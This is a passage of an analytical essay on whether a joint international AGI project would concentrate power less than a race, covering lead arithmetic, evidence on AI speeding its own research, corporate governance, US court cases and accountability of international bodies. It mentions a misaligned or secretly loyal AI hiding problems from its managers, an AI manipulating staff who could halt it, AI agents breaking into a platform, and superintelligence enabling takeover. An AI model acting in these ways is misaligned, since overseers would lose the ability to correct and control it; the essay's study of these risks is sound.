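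MacAskill's joint project, unlike an American one, includes a way to address the problem with China. It would invite China to join, and would offer it money and access even if it stayed out, provided it stopped training frontier models. China might still refuse, since the United States would hold most of the votes.

Security matters to both sides. A RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that, without government help, companies might be unable to protect their model weights from determined states. MacAskill counts government involvement as an advantage of a joint project over private companies. Hadshar thinks the US government could provide strong security for two to five projects, which would reduce the need to merge them.

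MacAskill and Hadshar and Davidson also have different expectations about what would happen without a joint project. In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill argues that if a private company came close to AGI, its government would probably step in and hastily set up a project without other countries. The choice would then be between a joint project and a US-only one, and his argument about power is much stronger for that comparison. Hadshar and Davidson expect heavy government involvement too, but think it could consist of contracts and partnerships with several companies.

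MacAskill has become more hesitant about his proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes make a monopoly less useful. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, reports that she is wary of international bodies that would put all AI development in one institution. According to Qureshi, she and MacAskill are both more enthusiastic about an international body that hires several competing developers. Those developers could still expose each other's misconduct, although they would all depend on the same customer. MacAskill's draft treaty would allow the project to hire only one developer.

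## Would a race end with one winner anyway?

If a race would end in a monopoly anyway, a joint project lets more governments share it. But if a race would leave several developers roughly level, a joint project creates a monopoly that wouldn't otherwise exist.

Whether a joint project is safer than a race can depend on how likely the race is to end with one winner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that concentrated power would cause 10 units of harm under a national winner, 4 under a joint project, and 1 under lasting competition. If a race has a probability p of ending with a national winner, its expected harm is 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p, which exceeds 4 when p is more than one third. Someone who puts p at 10% should then oppose a joint project on grounds of power, and someone who puts it at 60% should favour one, even if they agree about how harmful each outcome would be.

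### From the first AGI to a decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and resources large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. In his note for Forethought on AGI and world government, MacAskill explains how the first project to build AGI might gain one, even if nobody planned it.

He starts by assuming that developers can align AGI, so someone has to decide what to align it to. The most obvious choice is to give the project's governing board final authority, including when the AI's written principles are unclear or need changing. By default, the board would then control the AGI and whatever the project built next. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.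 Unless others quickly restrained the project, it would in practice be a world government.

MacAskill calls these examples speculative. He also describes a much less dramatic possibility, in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. The outcome depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion.

Speed matters because faster progress turns the same head start into a bigger difference in ability. Scale depends on how long the rapid progress lasts. If AI improved very quickly for two months and then stalled, a rival two months behind would reach the same level soon afterwards. Concentration is how well the project can manage without outsiders. A developer that rents its data centres, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, needs the owners to cooperate, and one that wants more chips needs chipmakers to supply them.

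MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but he says only that nobody can rule out one that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. That possibility is a good reason to plan for a single winner, though it doesn't show that one is likely. A single winner would require the explosion to have all three features and everyone else to fail to intervene.

### When progress would keep accelerating

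The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has tried to make the assumption about speed more precise. One of its researchers, Eli Lifland, described its model in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In its simplest form, the model covers improvements in software alone, with a fixed supply of chips, and the result depends mainly on two numbers:

- M is how much each improvement helps research. A tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by 10 to the power M.
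- β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. A tenfold gain in software efficiency requires 10 to the power β times as much accumulated research.

If M is greater than β, each gain comes sooner than the one before. Suppose β is 2, so that each tenfold gain takes 100 times as much research as the last. If M is 3, each gain makes research 1,000 times faster, and the next one takes about a tenth as long. If M is 1, research becomes only ten times faster, and the next gain takes about ten times as long.

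Lifland's group bases M partly on surveys about how much better AI companies' best researchers are than the median researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. It sets β by fitting the model to AI's progress since the early or mid-2010s. Lifland says the estimates behind M are very uncertain, so the model is better at showing what an explosion would require than whether one will happen.

### A small lead in very few hands

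A race could concentrate power even if the winner was only slightly ahead. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Lifland and five co-authors write that they do not expect the winner to have "much of a lead". They also do not expect people to keep control of superintelligent AI if the race continues. But if the companies managed to align it, they say, a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences "for some months", and some of the options those AIs offered would amount to taking over the world.

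Whether a lead of a few months would be enough depends on how the group used it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and others published in 2025, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. The industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots, follows in 2028. On that schedule, a group a few months ahead could lose its lead before it had built much of an army. It would do better to spend the time on things that need little construction, such as sabotaging its rivals or winning over its own government.

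Lifland suggests several ways a small lead could grow. He calls two months "a very wide range" during a fast takeoff. Chips would be worth much more to the company with the best AI, so it might be able to buy them from companies with worse AI. It could also use its AI to lobby the government. Even without better technology, a company could probably crush its competitors if officials used its AI all the time and did what its chief executive wanted. He is unsure how strong these effects would be, and he thinks three roughly equal companies would be much better than one for avoiding concentrated power.

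### What a twelve-week lead is worth

A head start matters more when AI is improving faster. If the leader is L weeks ahead and capability doubles every D weeks, the leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. "Capability" here means how much useful work AI can do on a given number of chips.

Suppose the lead is 12 weeks. If capability doubles every 24 weeks, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The follower could make up the difference by using about 40% more chips. If capability doubles every two weeks, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^6, or 64, and no rival could make that up by buying chips.

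The table also includes a lead of 30 weeks, or about seven months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by that much on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

| Capability doubles every | 12-week lead | 30-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 weeks | 2 times | 5.7 times |
| 4 weeks | 8 times | 181 times |
| 2 weeks | 64 times | 32,768 times |

The last figure requires 15 doublings in a row, so it depends on the scale of the explosion as well as its speed. Forethought's example of a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year falls between the bottom two rows. At a steady rate, that gain would make a 12-week lead worth a factor of about 14.

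### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the follower takes the same path as the leader, a fixed number of weeks behind. Theft could suddenly end the lead. In *AI 2027*, China starts well behind but closes the gap to a few months by stealing the leading company's model weights. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would have to steal again or do good research of its own to keep up.

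Bottlenecks could slow the leader down. Lifland's newer model separates writing code from choosing and interpreting experiments. In that model, even unlimited coding labour would make software research only about 15 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The original model behind *AI 2027* also gave too little weight to improvements becoming harder to find, and correcting this is one reason Lifland now considers such rapid progress by 2027 less likely. A bottleneck that everyone faces equally gives followers time to catch up, but a shortage of chips would help whoever already had the most.

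Copying a discovery is usually easier than making one, and the companies behave as if they fear being copied. When the evaluation organisation METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy would be pointless if rivals could not use what they learned.

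Copying also has limits. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that a country that always follows has to keep paying to recreate what the leader has done, while the leader earns money to fund its next advance. They also expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases once the models become dangerous enough, which would make copying harder just when a lead mattered most.

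Governments might intervene before anyone wins the race. MacAskill warns that countries expecting the first AGI project to rule them might steal its weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it militarily. If a private company were leading, its own government could also take it over. Intervention could prevent a single winner, but it might do so by starting a war.

### How close the companies are

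The lead among AI companies has changed often. According to a chart by Globaia, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index passed from one laboratory to another 12 times between March 2023 and mid-2026, or about once every three months.

A company that is behind can catch up within months, as Google did. On 30 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on a broad index of AI ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model above its lighter Flash class had scored 30, and it would have been a mistake to drop Google from the race because of that score. A third company could still have been ahead of both, and only selected users could use Argon at the time.

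Developers who publish their weights are further behind. Epoch AI put their lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) points out that the real gap is probably larger, because companies do not always release their best models. This problem affects every comparison of public models, including those between the leading companies. A developer in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have strong reasons to keep its best model to itself, so a runaway lead might not show up in public scores until it was very large.

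The cost of a given level of ability can fall quickly too. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 in September's comparison, one point below GPT-6 Astra. Judging by figures from Artificial Analysis, it cost about 74 cents per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. Falling costs help people who want to use a given level of AI, but they do not make the most advanced AI cheap to build. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections that the cost of the leading training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

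Some argue that the high cost of training and low cost of serving each extra customer push the industry towards a natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several. So far, several companies have been willing to pay for training. If costs keep rising, some may eventually drop out.

Experts disagree about how many developers will be able to build frontier AI. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal describe a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran between 30 April and 16 June 2026. For 2035, 46% of respondents expected only two or three developers to be capable of it, while 54% expected dozens. Few chose anything in the middle. The narrow majority for dozens may partly reflect the respondents' ages. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older, and only 32% of that group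 expected two or three developers, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49.

The survey's most concentrated option was two or three developers, so we can't tell from it how many experts expect a single winner. When asked what might change their forecasts, more than 60% said that nationalising a leading laboratory would concentrate frontier AI, and 43% said the same of a binding international treaty. Many respondents therefore think such a treaty would reduce the number of developers, as a joint project would.

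### Is AI already speeding up its own research?

A close race could still end with a runaway winner if one company's AI began to speed up its research much more than anyone else's. Google DeepMind has made two statements about this that are hard to reconcile. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

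Different definitions may explain part of the difference. In that article, recursive self-improvement includes AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI could do a lot of this without speeding up the whole process much, if the slowest steps still needed people. At Google DeepMind, the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Even so, it is odd to call something a major factor in progress if it has not sped progress up significantly. The safety report's statement is more careful, but the interview is more recent.

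The evidence from Anthropic points to faster progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. If such an increase cut capability's doubling time from 24 weeks to 12, a 12-week lead would give an advantage of a factor of 2 instead of 1.4, which is still small compared with a factor of 64.

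METR's estimate is very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check much of the evidence because of Anthropic's redactions. The abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026).

AI still does poorly when it has to make a discovery by itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had just published and the models had never seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars of computing, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. This early result, based on a comparison with a single human discovery, fits the timeline in Anthropic's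 *When AI builds itself*, where agents already hand hours of work to other agents, but building and training their own successors is still in the future.

If Anthropic's research is speeding up and Google DeepMind's is not, the gap between them should grow. The evidence on the two companies is not comparable enough to show this, because METR compared rates of progress over time while Google DeepMind assessed its whole research process. Applying the same measure to every leading laboratory every few months would be a better test.

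### One leading company or one leading country

The lead in AI has often passed between companies, but not between countries. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. China's lag has ranged from four to 14 months. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European companies six to 12 months behind the frontier.

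Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed. Both findings could be right, because a lag of a few months can show up as a small difference in test scores.

Computing power is even more unequal. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. China would therefore have a fifth of the United States' computing power. If it was also 30 weeks behind in software, and capability doubled every 24 weeks, it could do about a twelfth as much AI work. This comparison treats the United States as a single competitor, but its chips are divided among rival companies. The American lead would be much less dangerous to other countries if those companies stayed independent of each other and of the government.

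American companies already have the strongest AI, so a joint project would give the governments of Germany or Japan a say over AI they would otherwise only buy. But Americans who worry about one company or one president having too much power would see the project replace several competing developers with one.

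## Who could restrain a national lab that had won?

If one lab pulled far ahead, its board could still fire the chief executive, a judge could block a president's order, and voters could change the government. These legal powers would matter only if people could enforce them against an organisation with the world's best AI, and perhaps only if they could do so within a few months.

### Boards, trustees and shareholders

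On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the right to fire him, but nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, which would have left it in charge of an almost empty company.

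The employees won because OpenAI could not operate without them. A company with AGI might operate with very few people, so its board could fire a popular chief executive without fearing a walkout. For the same reason, a chief executive could ignore both the staff and the board, as long as the AI and the people running the data centres kept following his instructions.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove those directors, and its safety committee could stop the release of a model. However, almost the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the foundation was not a very independent check.

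Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, has a more elaborate system. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and Lichtenberg points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the public can buy only one.

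On general matters, then, the founders win every vote in which they act together, and the other shareholders have no voting power in the Banzhaf sense. Those shareholders matter when the founders disagree, because if most of the remaining founders cannot agree, the founders' special votes generally follow the vote of the holders of publicly traded shares (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

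Anthropic's trust is the main formal counterweight to the founders, but its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop something, they would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the executives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the filing as letting founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. That is a serious weakness, because founders and employees were on the same side in OpenAI's dispute.

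The courts would give outsiders little help with any of this. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. A person harmed by the company who owned no shares would need some other legal claim.

MacAskill objects more broadly, in Forethought's note on AGI and world government, that companies did not design their governance to control political power and nobody has tested whether it can. By default, he argues, a private AGI would obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. If it obeyed the chief executive, a dictatorship would be likely. If it obeyed the governing bodies, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them once AGI existed. Even if the governing bodies did their job perfectly, the largest shareholders, a small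 fraction of society, would hold power over everyone else.

### When the government steps in

MacAskill expects the company's own government to intervene before things go that far. In February 2026 the US government threatened to intervene over a much smaller matter than AGI. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, and nobody connected with the department could work with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without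 the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose to exclude the company. Exclusion could cost an ordinary contractor billions of dollars, but it would do little to restrain a lab that had already won, because the lab would keep its model weights and might no longer need the government's money. Compelling the lab to comply would work better, provided officials knew how strong its AI was and acted while they still had more power than the lab.

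The government might also find it hard to do without the AI. In April, while the government was defending the label in court, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. According to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model.

Supporters of the department think it was right to resist Anthropic's conditions. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not embed itself in military systems and then keep a veto over lawful operations. In its view, officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war. This argument would be stronger against a company with AGI, whose executives could veto far more than a contract. But it depends on the officials continuing to answer to the public after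 they take control of the AI.

Governments can also restrain a company without taking it over. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The suit shows that a state can act when the federal government does not, although California took about four months to file it.

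By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would let the government block dangerous models and put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. These powers could restrain a private winner, but the president's own executive branch would hold them.

### What the courts could do about a president

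The best-known American ruling on presidential takeovers of industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. The companies sued, and Truman returned the mills after the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress gave him the power to seize them.

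*Youngstown* might protect an AI company less than it protected the steelmakers. In a separate opinion that later judges have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Truman admitted he had not met the conditions of the laws that allowed seizures. A president who took control of a lab's output could cite the Defense Production Act, and the courts would have to decide how much the Act allows. If Congress had funded a government project from the start, there might be no seizure to challenge.

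Anthropic invoked *Youngstown* in 2026, without success. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Defense Department was relying on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Her temporary order held until she gave final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. The Defense Department had defended the label by warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation, but the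 government eventually stopped relying on that claim. Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once it was on the department's systems.

Lin rejected the *Youngstown* argument, however, because Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked the power to tell agencies to stop using a product. The company won mainly because it had rights, including free speech. A government-owned lab would not have those rights against the president, so nationalising a winner would remove the legal claims that worked best in this case.

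The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a separate exclusion two to one on 25 September. It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product so that it stops working as the government wants, and the majority held that motive does not matter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's answer to the point about remote access: the department cannot rely on AI that remains "trapped in amber". The department will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

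The majority was right that whoever trains the next model has power over those who depend on it. That gives a government good reason to worry about a private winner, but it would give everyone else equally good reason to worry about a government that did the training itself.

The D.C. judges were also reluctant to overrule the executive on national security, and in April they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the department obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". A president could make a much stronger national security argument about AGI, especially in a race with China.

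Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's judgment prevents the wider boycott.

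Secrecy could stop such a case from starting. Anthropic knew what the government had done because the president announced it on social media. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the people suing could not show that the government was about to intercept their messages. People who suspected a classified AGI project of abuse could have the same difficulty.

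Foreigners could expect even less protection from American courts than Americans could. People outside the United States have few rights under its Constitution, so a judge who stopped a president from using AGI against Americans might have no grounds to stop its use against Germans. Domestic checks are better suited to preventing a dictatorship in the United States than to stopping the country from dominating others.

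### Congress, elections and the states

Congress could cut off a government project's money or change the law that governed it. The Constitution bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. But members can only refuse to fund something they know about, and only a handful knew what the Manhattan Project was for while Congress was funding it. An AGI project might also earn enough to stop needing Congress's money, unless the law made it hand over its income.

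A president can veto most of what Congress might do, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Declaring a national emergency gives a president access to more than a hundred special powers, and Congress can end the emergency only by passing a resolution, which the president can also veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override either veto.

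Elections come at fixed times. The last congressional elections were in November 2026, the next are in November 2028, and the next presidential term begins in January 2029. If the transition to superintelligence took place in 2027, it would be over before voters had a regular chance to respond.

The states run those elections, which makes it harder for a president to cancel them. States also have their own courts, police and budgets. But a state has much less power over the federal government than over a company. California can sue OpenAI under state law, whereas federal law would probably prevent it from regulating a national AGI project in the same way.

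### Officials and the press

An unlawful order achieves nothing if the people who receive it refuse to carry it out. In February, however, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, ordered their staff to stop using Anthropic's products, most within hours of Trump's post. Lin later found that these orders broke the law. This is a limited test, because officials have little moral reason to resist replacing software, and they might well refuse to help with a coup. Their refusal would be less of a safeguard if AI loyal to a leader could do their jobs.

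Other people did object. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting their competitor, as did retired senior officers and 149 former judges. They could do this because the dispute was public, and reporters had been covering it since January.

The press sometimes wins quickly in court, even when the government claims national security is at stake. In June 1971 the government sued to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers 17 days after the first article. But those newspapers already had the documents. To report on a secret AGI project, the press would probably need a leak, and the few people with access would risk prison by providing one.

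### How long the checks take

The table shows how long some of these checks have taken and how much a lab's AI could improve in that time if its capability doubled every four weeks, which is far faster than any rate seen so far.

| Check | Time taken | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary court order for Anthropic, 2026 | 27 days from Trump's order | 2 times |
| Supreme Court ruling on the steel mills, 1952 | 55 days from the seizure | 4 times |
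| Final judgment for Anthropic in California, 2026 | 181 days from Trump's order | 88 times |
| D.C. Circuit ruling against Anthropic, 2026 | 200 days from the company's petition | 141 times |

New laws would be slower still. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the three federal proposals, would not take effect for 18 months. Even if capability doubled only every 24 weeks, it would grow almost tenfold in that time.

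An emergency order from a judge is therefore the only outside check here that would clearly arrive in time, and it would need a plaintiff, a judge willing to act before seeing all the evidence, and a government willing to obey. Slower checks can still have an effect in advance, because an official who expects to be on trial in two years may refuse an order today. That works only while the official believes the courts will still have power over the project then.

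### Safeguards inside a government project

People inside a project could act much faster than any court. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a centralised US project, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague. That colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, so that it could not manipulate them. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. More senior people would have to approve a longer halt, and the board would make the final decision.

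The board would also vote before and after a model's main training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to new systems. For each vote, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead was safe. Continuing would require a supermajority, so a minority of the board could stop the project.

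For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. A surrogate could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. She also wants Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections. Contractors are currently protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, which may be hard to prove about an AI that has not yet done any harm. She would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

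These safeguards suit an accident better than an abuse of power. The president could order an immediate halt if the AI became dangerous, but if he were the danger, someone would have to stop the project against his wishes. The board could vote to do so, with authority from Congress, but it would have no police or soldiers to enforce the vote. If the president ordered the data centre to keep running, the board would have to go to court, which would again mean waiting weeks or months for a ruling.

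Sending information outside the executive branch could make the design more robust. Hastings-Woodhouse would send reports of dangerous capabilities to the board, designated executive officials, and the project's audit and risk teams. If a few members of Congress from both parties received the same reports at the same time, a president could not keep them secret by controlling the project's staff. This would also increase the risk of leaks.

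### A winner in China

The Chinese government could restrain a private winner more easily than the American government could. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start, and Ant complied. A Chinese lab that reached AGI first would have little chance of keeping it from the state.

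Much less would then restrain the state. The Communist Party controls the courts, the legislature and most of the press, and the army serves the party. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position could not expect a judge to find that the government had punished it for its opinions. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, so Xi Jinping has no fixed date for leaving office.

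Other senior party members are the most plausible check. They forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, without an election or a court case. But both men had less power than Deng Xiaoping, who supported their removal. Xi leads the party, the state and the armed forces, so colleagues who wanted to stop him from taking control of an AGI would have no more powerful leader to support them.

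## To whom would an international project answer?

A board of representatives from several governments would supervise the director of a joint AGI project. Each representative would take instructions from their government, and each democratic government would answer to its voters. Every citizen of those democracies would therefore have some formal control over the AI, but in practice that control would weaken at almost every step.

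### From the voter to the AI

Voters choose a government every few years, usually for reasons that have little to do with foreign affairs. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *On Democracy* (1998) that even citizens of long-established democracies find it extremely difficult to control important foreign policy decisions. They would have even less control over a secret AGI project, because voters cannot punish a government for decisions they don't know about.

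The link between a government and its representative is stronger. *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* (Moravcsik, 2004) points out that European governments can recall or re-instruct their representatives in Brussels at will. Members of an AGI project could do the same if they knew what instructions to give. But if only the representative and a few advisers had clearance to see the test results, ministers would depend on the person they were supposed to direct. Even a representative who followed instructions could be outvoted.

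The board would then have to control the managers, who would run the project every day and decide what the board saw. The World Bank has a board of state representatives that makes policy and a separate inspection panel that checks whether the staff follow it. An AGI board would need inspectors too, and they would have to work quickly. If the AI's capability doubled every four weeks and the board met every twelve, it would grow eightfold between meetings.

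Finally, the managers would have to control the AI. They can discipline a human employee, and the employee can refuse an improper order or report it. Managers could retrain or shut down an AI, but only if they noticed a problem, and a misaligned or secretly loyal AI might hide it.

A national project would have the same problem with its AI, and its managers would also know more than the officials supervising them. A joint project mainly adds the board, where countries compete to get what they want. Dahl thinks officials fill such gaps by bargaining among themselves. He does not regard them as despots, since elections make them watch public opinion and they restrain each other, but he does not consider the bargaining democratic.

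### Seven ways to hold a project to account

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) defines accountability as a right to hold someone to a set of standards, judge whether they have met those standards, and punish them if they haven't. People can claim this right because they granted the power in question or because it affects them. The two claims often conflict. The World Bank answers to the US Treasury because the Treasury helped grant its power, and to the poor people its loans are meant to help because its decisions affect them. An AGI project's member governments would have a claim because they granted its power, and almost everyone else would have one because the project would affect them.

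Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. They were not writing about AI, but their list shows how much a joint project's good behaviour would depend on its need for other people. The last column of the table assumes that AI can earn the project's income and do nearly all its work.

| Mechanism | How it would restrain the project at first | What would be left later |
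|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Managers can dismiss, demote or reward staff. | Little, because there would be few staff to discipline. |
| Supervisory | Governments can restrict the project or remove its director. | The legal power, which works only if the AI and the guards at the data centres obey the board. |
| Fiscal | Governments can cut the project's budget. | Nothing, unless they still control its income. |
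| Legal | Courts can limit the project's authority or punish its officials. | The rulings, if anyone can enforce them. |
| Market | Lenders can demand higher interest and customers can buy elsewhere. | Almost nothing, since the project would not need loans and would have no close competitor. |
| Peer | Similar organisations can expose misconduct or refuse to cooperate. | Very little. A monopoly has few peers even at the start. |
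| Reputational | Public criticism can cost the project prestige and support. | Only the leaders' concern for their good name. |

Losing fiscal accountability would matter most. Grant and Keohane think multilateral organisations are more accountable in many ways than powerful states, largely because governments supervise them closely and pay their bills. A joint AGI project would at first depend heavily on its members' money, since its largest training run might cost $1 trillion. But if it succeeded, it would soon stop needing that money. Grant and Keohane find that self-financing autocracies, such as North Korea, are very hard to hold accountable, and a project with AGI might resemble them more than the World Bank.

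A treaty could send all the project's income to national treasuries and make the project apply for a new budget every year. That rule would be useful while the members could still enforce it, but a director who already controlled the AI could keep the money.

Losing the workers would weaken several mechanisms, because employees can give evidence in court, talk to reporters, or warn their own governments. All seven mechanisms depend on information, and less of it would get out with fewer people inside the project.

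Supervision is the mechanism most likely to survive, and AGI might strengthen it. If the developers trained the AI to obey the whole board's decisions and refuse any order from the director that conflicted with them, the board would have firmer control over the AI than most boards have over human staff. Member governments should therefore care at least as much about whose instructions the AI follows as about who can dismiss the director. But an AI that always obeyed the board would not protect the public if the board misused its power.

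Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which comes after an action, from checks and balances, which require several parties to agree before it. The threat of later punishment would not deter a director who expected AGI to protect him from it. Rules requiring members' consent before a training run or a release would therefore be more useful than the right to punish afterward. If those rules failed, the members might have to cut off the project's electricity or send in soldiers, which Grant and Keohane would call coercion.

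### Could an international project be democratic?

Dahl argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". For it to be one, citizens would need ways to influence it that worked about as well as those they have at home. They would also have to follow its decisions about as closely as they follow national politics, which would require public debate and politicians competing for international office. Elected representatives would then have to control the organisation's officials. Dahl considered it highly unlikely that all this would happen. The European Union already had elections and a parliament, yet he thought bargaining among officials still settled most of its important decisions.

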